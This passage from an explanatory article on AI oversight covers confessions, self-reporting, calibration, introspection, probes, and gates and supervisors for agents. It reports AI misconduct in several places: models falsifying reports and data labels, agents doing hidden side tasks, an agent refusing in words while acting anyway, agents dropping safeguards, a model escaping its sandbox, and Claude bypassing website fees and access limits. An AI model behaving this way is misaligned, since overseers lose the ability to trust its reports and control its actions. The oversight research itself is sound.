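The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The left-hand column shows how much the later version's honesty depended on the grader, even though that version looks more honest than the earlier one in the right-hand column. The team's companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports the same pattern in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

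The experiment did not involve confessions, and models normally receive safety training before release, but it suggests one way confessions could fail without warning. A model that follows its grader would learn that the confession judge rewards honesty, and it would confess accurately in every test. It might stop if it concluded that nobody was scoring the report, or that the reader preferred good news. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model with this tendency can behave exactly like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

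Developers could also cause this problem by using confessions to train away bad behaviour. The ML Safety Newsletter warns that this may make confessions less useful, because it favours models that hide their misbehaviour as well as models that behave well. In the example of the rewritten tests, the agent would again lose its points for the task if it confessed.

Rewarding the report separately does not fully isolate it from the main answer, because the same network produces both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter into a small set of additional weights, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Developers switch these off while the main model works, so training the reporter cannot change the main model's behaviour.

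### When nothing rewards the report

The alternative to a separate reward is to score only the task and hope that honest reporting survives. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training the same small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles. The model started with a habit of admitting failures, and the reward depended only on the puzzle.

The 20 trained models had fairly similar abilities, solving 34% to 49% of the puzzles, but they admitted 26% to 90% of their failures. In the most extreme of eight further tests, the researchers restarted training ten times from the same halfway point and changed only the random choices that followed. The resulting models admitted 11% to 88% of their failures.

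The researchers found the same instability with "Thanks for the question," a phrase unrelated to failure. Without a rule for when to use it, some trained models never wrote it and others used it up to 90% of the time. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to include it, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. This supports OpenAI's decision to reward reports separately, although Feng and colleagues did not test confessions.

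Their results also mean that developers cannot test one version of a model and assume the next will report failures equally well. Most of the experiments used very small models, but admissions also varied widely across eight training runs of a model with 32 billion weights. The researchers made reporting more consistent by penalizing changes from the starting model's behaviour on failed answers, but this reduced the small models' success at the task.

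Prompting a model for a separate report, without training it for the task, may not be enough. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested a structured self-report that a model was prompted to write along with its answer. The report mirrored the answer's text, so it could not serve as an independent check. OpenAI's confessions differ in that the model is trained to write them and does so after finishing its answer.

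### Agents that flag themselves during a task

A confession made after the fact may come too late if the agent can do irreversible harm. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, published on OpenAI's alignment blog, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool while misbehaving.

The researchers created simulated jobs in which an agent had a hidden side task as well as its official one. They inserted a call to the reporting tool next to each action that served the side task, then trained models on these edited examples. They aimed to make the report an automatic part of covert misbehaviour, and therefore hard to leave out, without trying to make the models honest or change their goals.

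In 15 new test environments, GPT-4.1 completed the hidden task undetected in 6% of runs, down from 56%. Agents almost never flagged harmless work. They did flag their own misbehavior, even when nobody had instructed them to misbehave.

The method had a weakness similar to that of confessions. When instructions presented the hidden task as routine and legitimate, agents reported it less often. A separate model that monitored the agent's actions tended to miss different cases, so using both gave the most reliable protection. Lee and colleagues also note that their agents have to report without being asked, while a model giving a confession is asked directly.

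### Use in deployed models

OpenAI presented confessions as a proof of concept that used relatively little computation and data. In January 2026, Barak and colleagues hoped to test them at a larger scale. As of late 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have announced a deployed model that routinely produces them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a different safeguard for that model, a separate monitor that reads the agent's actions and chain of thought whenever outside customers use the model with tools. Astra's ordinary reports also improved on those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra misrepresented its work a quarter as often as Sol on programming tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, and it was a tenth as likely to leave out that a search tool was unavailable when that happened.

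But GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought had become less informative. The model was better at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. This strengthens the case for a report that does not depend on the chain of thought, as long as models answer truthfully when asked.

Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra did not always do so. In a simulated research task, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the testers asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction.

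## How well language models can detect their own internal states

A model can honestly report only what it can detect, so OpenAI's reward for honest confessions does little to reveal mistakes that the model has not detected.

An overseer might want a model to report its confidence that a result is right, the reasoning behind the result, and what its activations represent. Activations are the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes text. Researchers can check stated confidence against the outcome, and they can check written reasoning by changing the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes. They check reports about activations by altering the activations and asking the model what it notices.

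### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated agent gives itself a 70% chance of completing each of many tasks, it will complete about 70% of them.

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks:

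- If it states 90% every time, each success adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each failure adds 0.9² = 0.81. The score is (60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.33.
- If it states 60% every time, each success adds 0.4² = 0.16 and each failure adds 0.6² = 0.36. The score is (60 × 0.16 + 40 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.24.

The agent that always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its overseer cannot tell which 40 tasks to check. An agent that states 95% on every task it completes and 90% on every task it fails has a Brier score of 0.33, yet an overseer who learned the pattern could find every failure.

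This ability to separate successes from failures is called discrimination. Researchers often measure it with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. An overseer can correct poor calibration by rescaling the estimates, but this cannot improve discrimination.

### Agents' predictions of their own success

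*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured both qualities on 100 difficult programming tasks. One copy of a model did the work, and another copy estimated the chance of success, either before the work began, at three points during it, or after seeing the finished change. In a further version, the second copy had to search the finished change for bugs before giving an estimate.

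| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate three-quarters through | Estimate after | Estimate after a bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

The Brier scores for the estimates made before and after the work ranged from 0.26 to 0.77, all worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would have scored by answering 50% every time.

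The estimates were also poor at separating successes from failures, with AUROC values between 0.51 and 0.64. Those made before any work did this slightly better than those made afterwards, perhaps because a plausible-looking change reassured the reviewer. But each model had only 22 to 35 successes, so this difference could be due to chance. Comparing the models' predictions did not help much either. Before the work began, all three models agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

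The agent's confidence estimates usually fell as the work went on, but they fell by about as much on tasks it completed as on tasks it failed. An overseer who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have been about as likely to interrupt a task it was going to complete as one it was going to fail.

Searching for bugs improved calibration for all three models. In one task, the ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance that a plausible one-line change would work. The reviewer told to look for faults found that another part of the program would leave out the new information, and estimated 25%. The change failed. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the bug search lowered the estimates equally for successes and failures, so simple rescaling would have worked better. For the other two models, it lowered them more for failures, although the evidence for this is weak.

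These were programming tasks, and newer models have since replaced all three models tested. The estimates also came from a copy of the model that had not done the work. The experiment therefore shows how well a model judges the work of an identical model, but not whether the working agent's activations held better information.

Training may help models detect their own internal states. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), agents learned to estimate at each step whether they would eventually reach their goal. During reinforcement learning, an agent attempts each task several times, and the results show whether its estimates were right, so checking them takes no extra work. After this training, the stated confidence of weak agents was a reliable early sign of whether they would succeed.

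### Whether written reasoning reflects what determined the answer

An overseer who distrusts a stated percentage can read the model's chain of thought instead. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what determined the answer.

In a common test, researchers ask a model the same question twice, with and without a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model chooses C only when it has seen the remark, the hint probably determined the answer. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

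*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) collects several results on this question. In tests published in 2025 by Chen and colleagues, reasoning models that used a hint disclosed it only 1% to 20% of the time, so an overseer reading only the written reasoning would have missed at least 80% of these influences. Young's 2026 comparison of 12 open models found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted the rate better than model size did. In another study, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without reducing accuracy.

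These percentages depend partly on the method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) finds that the score changes with the classifier used to decide whether the reasoning acknowledges a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that it also varies with where and how the prompt delivers the hint. A rate from one test may therefore not apply to an agent that encounters hints in files and web pages.

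Hint tests cover only one kind of omission. A chain of thought that leaves out a hint may still contain steps the model needed to reach its answer.

### Planting a concept in a model's activations

To find out whether a model can report on its activations, researchers need to know what those activations contain. Anthropic solved this problem by putting something there. It first published the experiments in 2025 on its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, and they also appear in a paper by Lindsey (2026), *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The method, called concept injection, has four steps:

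1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and record its activations just before it answers. Subtract the average activations for other words. The remaining list of numbers represents the concept of bread.
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network, and that they do so only in some trials.
3. Multiply the list by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at one layer while the model reads the question and writes its answer.
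4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

The word "bread" appears nowhere in the new conversation, so a model that names it must have drawn on the altered activations. But an injection also makes a model more likely to write about bread, so the model might do that first and only then claim to detect something, based on that text.

Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, made the claim before writing the word, and wrote coherently. A second model judged the answers. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. Without an injection, it and the other released models raised no false alarms in 100 trials, though the actual false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%.

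Lindsey also asked unrelated questions whose answer was plainly no. The same injections did not increase the number of "yes" answers to these questions, so they were not simply making the model say "yes" more often.

In one failed trial, the injected concept affected the model's writing but not its report. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections could make the model write incoherently or talk about nothing but the concept.

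Success also depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one. Only two of the 50 answers under injection suggested awareness of the injected concept. This open question is closer to what an overseer would have to ask, because overseers usually do not know in advance what might go wrong inside an agent.

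### Detecting a disturbance without identifying it

Outside researchers could not alter Claude's activations, so they repeated the experiment on open models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported detecting an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent trials, and Llama 3.1 405B in up to 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, though there were only 30 and 50 such trials.

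The models were much worse at identifying the concept, naming it correctly in at most 14% of trials at any layer. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words unrelated to the injected concept, and 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. An agent's report that something is unusual can therefore still be useful, but an overseer should not trust the agent's explanation of what it is.

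Qwen's reports of injected thoughts may partly reflect a general tendency to agree. At one setting, injections also led it to report that it felt as though it had hands in 29% of coherent trials. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than that, so the tendency to agree does not explain the whole effect.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects changes injected into its activations. By default, some features in the later layers push the model to answer "no" when asked whether it detects an injection. When an injection disturbs the activations, features in earlier layers suppress these later features, and the model can answer "yes". In another model, this ability appeared only after the training stage that teaches a model to prefer one response to another.

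Training had also suppressed the ability. When the researchers removed the part of Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. If one run in 100 contained a real disturbance, a monitor with those rates would raise about 64 true alarms and 723 false ones in 10,000 runs. About 92% of its alarms would be false because real disturbances would be so rare, as faults are on a spacecraft.

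### Observing a state or inferring it

A model can infer something about its state by reading its own earlier output, much as a person who sees her hands shaking may conclude that she is nervous. Lindsey gives the example of a model that works out from its unusual replies that a user has manipulated it. Such inferences can be helpful, but an overseer could get most of the same information from another careful reader of the transcript.

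Researchers look for privileged access, meaning that a model has information about its own state that is not available from its inputs and outputs. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) summarises mixed results. Models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. In a test of judgments about language, however, the apparent advantage of self-report came largely from similarities between models.

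Lederman and Mahowald tested whether models detect injections by noticing odd text in the conversation. They edited the conversation so that the model seemed to have written the concept word, such as "Bread.", for no reason. If models inferred an injection from odd text, they should have claimed one even when nothing had been injected, but they never did. When there was an injection, the visible word helped models name the concept much more than it helped them detect the injection. Detection therefore seems to depend on something internal, while naming the concept depends partly on the text.

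Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that the injection test requires internal information, but question what the models do with it. They added trials that left the activations unchanged and instead used the prompt to make the model's state unusual, for example by telling it that it was obsessed with a concept. Two models that had passed the original test often labelled these trials as injections too. When the models had to choose between a manipulated prompt, altered activations and no change, none could reliably tell which had occurred.

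Singh and colleagues compare this with a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a threshold. The rule could be accurate without containing any representation of the system's own state. They conclude that the test does not show introspection, not that models are incapable of it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) defends a more favourable reading. In its task, the model has no earlier output from which it could infer an injection. Altering certain internal components changed whether the model reported an injection and where it said the injection was.

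A crude but dependable detector would be enough for oversight, but models' reports about their internal states are not yet dependable. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested a model that processes both images and text, and found that deleting one sentence from the prompt cut correct reports of an injected concept from 34.7% to 10%. Asking about the injected concept before the image's contents cut them to zero. There were no false alarms in 62 trials under any wording, so a change in the prompt could disable the detector without any outward sign.

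Smaller models may be unable to detect their own internal states at all. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) took over 78,000 measurements on eight open models, the largest with 15 billion weights. The models' reports had an AUROC of 0.5007, almost exactly chance. However, after training on this kind of report, one of the models correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, even though it had not seen those alterations in training.

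### Probes as internal sensors

Ferrara also read the activations directly with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. To build one, researchers collect activations from many runs for which they know the truth, such as whether the answer was correct. A typical probe is linear, so it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

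p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b but does not change the model.

A probe is like a sensor because it does not depend on the model's reports about itself, just as the current sensor on Deep Space 1 did not depend on the switch's own position reading. Unlike most spacecraft sensors, a probe needs labelled examples of the condition it should detect. It also needs access to the model's activations, which the developer has but customers who use the model over the internet usually do not.

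In Ferrara's tests, probes could tell runs with altered activations from unaltered runs in 95.8% of cases for one model and 75% for another, although the models' own answers were no better than guesses. Information about the change had reached the last layer before the answer. A third model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but stated lower confidence in it when its activations had been altered.

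A probe can also predict ordinary mistakes better than a model's stated confidence does. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise when a model's reasoning would end in a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. For one small model, the probe's AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. The model's average confidence rating was 4.87 out of 5 when it was right and 4.55 when it was wrong. The probe's AUROC for this model was the highest among the five models tested on separate problems, and the probes for the other four scored between 0.72 and 0.85.

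*Claim Laundering* (2026) found a similar gap in models that judge whether an agent's action has worked. On a simulated shopping site, the models' final scores had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65, while probes reached 1.00. The paper warns that obvious cues in the text could explain the perfect result. On descriptions of phone screens, where such cues were weaker, probes reached 0.77 to 0.80, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that read only the text.

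Probes can also test whether a model is still working out its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that on easy factual questions, a probe could read the final answer from the activations long before a monitor could find it in the written reasoning. On difficult science questions, the model seemed more often to be working out its answer as it wrote. It changed direction in its reasoning almost only in responses where the probe showed a large shift in the predicted answer. Stopping the model once the probe was confident reduced the text generated on the easier questions by up to 80%, with similar accuracy.

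### What a probe reading means

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about saying that a model "knows" whatever a probe can read. The researchers altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence it was, so a random guess would be right 11.1% of the time.

| Stage of training | Probe correct | Model correct |
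|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| After the main training | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The information was available early in training, long before the model could report it. A probe could identify the sentence 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network. Such a network has learned nothing, so the probe must have detected a trace that the network's structure carries forward automatically. Rubin and colleagues add that a model may succeed at this task because the trace is easy to read, in which case its success would be little evidence that it can access the rest of its processing.

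A probe may also detect something other than what its users intend. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tested whether a probe could read models' final answers as they wrote their conclusions. The probe did no better than chance sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, but it was right about 86% of the time one token before. It may have detected only the next word, so a readable answer does not prove that the model has decided. Similarly, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations early in the reasoning added little to predictions of success based on a question's difficulty. They could still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

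A probe that accurately detects an error partway through a task may not help an overseer predict whether the final result will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. Probes detected the corrupted result with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five tests, but were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong, because the models sometimes recovered from the error. A probe for corrupted results would therefore raise many alarms about work that ended in a correct answer.

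Probes also need training examples from the setting where they will operate. *Claim Laundering* reports that a probe trained on artificial phone screens had an AUROC of only 0.63 on real ones.

### Whether models use these signals

Models use some internal signals to guide their behaviour. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an option to decline. GPT-4o tended to decline when the probability it had assigned to its chosen answer was below about 77%. This probability predicted whether it would decline far better than the question's difficulty did.

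To test whether confidence caused the choice, the researchers altered Gemma 3 27B's confidence. They took the difference between its activations on questions where it was more confident and those where it was less confident, then added or subtracted that difference. The model normally declined 28.2% of questions, but it declined 66.5% when they lowered its confidence and 7% when they raised it. Raising its confidence did not give it more knowledge. Of the questions it answered, it got 59.2% right when they lowered its confidence the most and 53.7% right when they raised it the most.

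Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into Claude Opus 4.1's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. But when the matching concept was also injected into its activations from before the word, it tended to accept the word as its own. Its answer apparently depended on an internal record of what it had been about to write, so altering that record could make it take responsibility for something it had not done.

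Correcting a mistake seems harder than declining to answer. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using their error signal to improve a model's mathematics, and none worked well. In the smaller of two models, generating 12 solutions and choosing the one the probe rated least likely to be wrong gave 62% accuracy, while choosing the most common answer gave 75%. Replacing activations from a wrong solution with those from a right one often made the output worse.

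They also asked the models to try again. Retrying every problem reduced accuracy by three percentage points. Retrying only the wrong answers, which required knowing the right ones, raised accuracy by just one point. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model repeats the same faulty computation when it tries to correct itself.

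## When software agents stop, ask for help or recover alone

Yuan and colleagues found that telling a model to try again seldom fixes its mistake. An agent that doubts its next step can also stop or ask a person. A software agent can often reach someone within minutes, whereas a spacecraft has to act alone when help would arrive too late. For the software agent, the main drawback of asking is that it takes up that person's time.

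### When a question is worth its cost

An agent should ask before acting when the expected harm of acting outweighs the disruption to the person it would ask. The expected harm is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the damage it would do.

Suppose an agent is about to change a program's settings, and there is a 2% chance that the change will cause a fault that takes 500 minutes to repair. Going ahead without asking would lead to an average of 10 minutes of repair work (0.02 × 500). If a person can prevent the fault by spending 5 minutes answering a question, the agent should ask. With these times, asking saves work on average whenever the chance of a fault is above 1%.

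This assumes that the person catches every mistake. Someone who catches only 40% of them saves 4 minutes per question on average and spends 5, so the agent should go ahead without asking. People who receive too many questions may start approving without reading, which makes every question less useful. A question sent at midnight may also hold up the work until morning.

When an action is irreversible, asking first is worthwhile at a lower risk of error. If a mistake would destroy the only copy of two weeks' work (80 hours, or 4,800 minutes), a 5-minute question saves time on average whenever the risk exceeds about 0.1%. Some damage, such as sending a customer's private data to a stranger, can't be repaired with any amount of work, so this calculation doesn't apply. The simplest policy for such actions is to ask every time.

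Agents' confidence estimates are too inaccurate for thresholds this fine. An agent that estimates a 0.5% risk when the real risk is 2% will calculate an expected harm of 2.5 minutes and not ask. Overseers can correct a constant bias, but in tests by Kaddour and colleagues, the estimates barely distinguished successes from failures. If an agent assigns the same risk to every action that could do a given amount of harm, it will ask about all of them or none. The type of action is a more reliable guide, because the harness doesn't need the agent's confidence estimate to recognise a command that deletes a file or sends an email.

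### How people and agents divide the decisions

By default, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, needs a person's approval for each action, but users can turn this off. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic thinks people move from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. The higher rate is only weak evidence of closer attention, since a person who approves every action has less need to interrupt.

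Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. The most common reasons for stopping were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
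| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In nearly a third of interruptions, users supplied context or corrections, some of which the agent might have obtained earlier by asking. But Claude itself categorized the reasons, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

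Anthropic also had Claude examine almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and Claude judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 250 tool calls takes about two irreversible actions. If each approval takes ten seconds, a person would need about 42 minutes to approve every call, but only about 20 seconds to approve the irreversible ones. The time saved would vary, because some jobs involve many more irreversible actions than others. Claude judged each call in isolation, so it could have missed harm that builds up over several steps.

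Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers seldom watched their agents work, and most never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning during a run. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. This fits Anthropic's finding that slow or excessive work was the second most common reason people interrupted an agent.

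The developers concentrated their effort before and after the run. They listed forbidden actions, agreed on a plan with the agent, split the work into small parts and reviewed the results. Correcting an agent midway was unreliable, and one developer usually had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Some also reviewed all the code after every fix, in case the agent had changed something else. An agent that asks a question early can avoid this extra work, because the answer can still change the plan.

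The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers could skip live monitoring because they gave their agents small tasks. The same habits would be riskier with an agent that runs overnight.

### Recovery that drops a safeguard

When a tool fails, an agent can often finish the job another way. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when the failed tool is a safeguard. Each task required a protective step before a sensitive one, such as backing up a file before changing it, scanning a document before uploading it, or checking access rights before querying a database. The researchers made services fail and then inspected the files, uploads and queries rather than relying on the agents' reports.

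The first experiment covered seven models and 12 tasks in 756 runs. When the researchers made the protective service fail, agents went on to act without the protection in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%). When failures occurred at random, they did so in 9 of 247 (3.6%). Agents also skipped the protection in 84 of the 251 runs (33.5%) in which every service worked. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs in which the researchers made the protective service fail.

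In the second experiment, which tested four models, agents dropped the protection after a failure in 314 of 1,296 runs. They still completed the task in 284 of those 314 runs (90%), so an overseer who checked only whether a document had arrived would not have known that it hadn't been scanned.

Clearer error messages made little difference. Agents dropped the protection in 43 of 143 runs when told that the service had failed, and in 48 of 142 when told that the outcome was unknown. In 68 runs, they continued even after a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing. DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse when failures were repeated. It dropped the protection in 7 of 36 runs with one introduced failure, and in 20 of 36 with up to three. Qwen Plus showed no such trend.

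A gate outside the agent prevented these losses by checking, just before each sensitive action took effect, whether the required protection was in place. The agent could use any tool to provide that protection. For example, any exact copy of the original file counted as a backup, but a copy made after the change did not.

In a further 864 runs, a third had no gate, and all 97 losses of protection occurred in those runs. Ma and colleagues point out that a correctly built gate should produce this result, because every sensitive action in the test had to pass through it. In a real system, the gate would not cover an action that reached its target by another route.

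Blocking unsafe actions also left legitimate work unfinished. When the protective service had failures, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks if the gate only blocked unsafe actions. It safely completed 21 of 33 if the gate also gave guidance on how to meet the missing condition. With this guidance, DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. If no safe route remains, Ma and colleagues count stopping as the correct result.

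### When a supervisor should step in

A gate can enforce only conditions that someone has written in advance. To catch other mistakes, developers can have a second model watch the agent. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested such supervisors on recorded runs in which agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock for a simulated online shop.

The supervisor saw each run up to the next irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, and either let the action proceed or replaced it. It could intervene only once and did not know whether the run would fail. The researchers then restored the shop to that moment, made the replacement and let the original agent finish the job five times. For comparison, they restarted the agent five times with its original action, because some runs would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway.

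Each intervention carried a 5-point penalty, so it was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. This is the same as the rule for asking, but measured in chances of success instead of minutes.

Five supervisors watched 87 runs, 62 of which were going to fail. Each supervisor intervened in at least 59 of those 62, and in one to eight of the 25 that were going to succeed. But the interventions raised the success rate of the failing runs by only 31 to 46 percentage points. The supervisors were better at recognising that a run needed help than at choosing when and how to intervene to save it.

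A model that explains failures well may still be poor at preventing them. When GPT-6.1 Sol saw a complete run and knew the run had failed, its corrections raised the success rate by 45 points. When it supervised the same runs live, the rate rose by 31 points. It tended to intervene early and make the agent read a document, but the agent still made the later decision and could repeat its mistake.

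Most of these runs were heading for failure, which made intervening look more worthwhile than it would be in ordinary work. One supervisor, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gained 43.5 points on average in failing runs and raised false alarms in 3 of the 25 successful ones, or 12%. Suppose that a false alarm costs 5 points and does no other harm:

- If 100 runs in 1,000 are heading for failure, the supervisor gains 100 × 43.5 = 4,350 points. It pays for 100 useful interventions and 108 false alarms, or 208 × 5 = 1,040 points.
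- If only 10 are heading for failure, it gains 435 points and pays for 10 useful interventions and about 119 false alarms, or 645 points.

At these rates, the supervisor is worth having only if more than about 1.5% of runs are heading for failure. The false-alarm rate, and therefore this threshold, is uncertain because the test included so few successful runs.

### Loops, watchdogs and the Simplex design

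The Remote Agent's deadlocked threads stopped, but an agent can also keep acting without making progress, which engineers call a livelock. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, describe an agent that correctly calculated an average profit from a file and then repeated the calculation until it reached its ten-turn limit. They counted three identical tool calls in a row as a livelock.

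They also observed drift, in which an agent refuses a harmful request in words but then starts to carry it out. When they asked seven models to delete a patient's record "just for fun", four wrote a refusal and then used their tools on the task anyway. In one run, the agent read the database and tried to run code to delete the record. An overseer who read only the refusal would have thought the agent had stopped. This was a small pilot with four tasks and older models, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how common they are.

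Engineers detect livelocks with a watchdog, a separate mechanism that intervenes when a system stops showing signs of progress. A poorly chosen sign can hide a failure or cause a false alarm. Curiosity's watchdog timer never fired because its countdown kept restarting after the rover's tasks had hung. A watchdog that counts identical tool calls would miss two agents that keep sending each other slightly different messages, as a pair in the *Agents of Chaos* study might have done for nine days. It would also raise a false alarm about an agent that checks once a minute whether a long calculation has finished. A fixed limit on time or money catches an endless conversation, but only after the agents have used up that time or money.

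Yu and colleagues also draw on the Simplex design, which pairs two controllers. One is complex and performs well, but nobody has verified that it is safe. The other is simple enough for engineers to verify, and it can override the complex one. Similarly, Earth Observing-1's fault protection could reject the AI agent's commands.

In a software agent, the language model is the complex controller. The simple one could be a short program that checks each tool call against a list of rules and ends the run if a call breaks one. Such a program cannot finish the agent's work, so stopping is usually its safe option. It can enforce only rules that someone can state exactly, such as "never write to this database", so it cannot check whether the agent has understood what the user wanted.

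Yu and colleagues designed a supervision layer of this kind and applied part of it, a detector, to their recorded runs. The detector flagged the unsafe tool call in every run with drift before the agent had changed anything. This is weak evidence that it would work in practice, because they adapted the detector from the program that had scored the same runs and did not test it on a working agent.

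### Working around a restriction

The persistence that helps an agent recover from a broken tool can also lead it to bypass a restriction. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, so it could submit code to GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time is no longer enough for agents that run for hours or days, because it does not reveal what the agent is trying to do over the whole run.

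Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes similar behaviour on real websites. Claude had done four kinds of things that Anthropic did not intend:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form
- getting around a fee or an access token to reach data
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

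*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that, in most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified each agency and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

These cases show a weakness in the rule for asking. If the agent considers only the user's time, a workaround will often seem better than a question. But the harm may fall on the website's owner, who set the restriction and whom nobody consults. An agent that meets a fee or a request for a password should therefore leave the decision to a person, even when it could easily get past the barrier. Requiring approval for every form that an agent sends to an outside organisation would also give someone a chance to stop a sensitive one, but that person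 would have to answer many questions about harmless forms.

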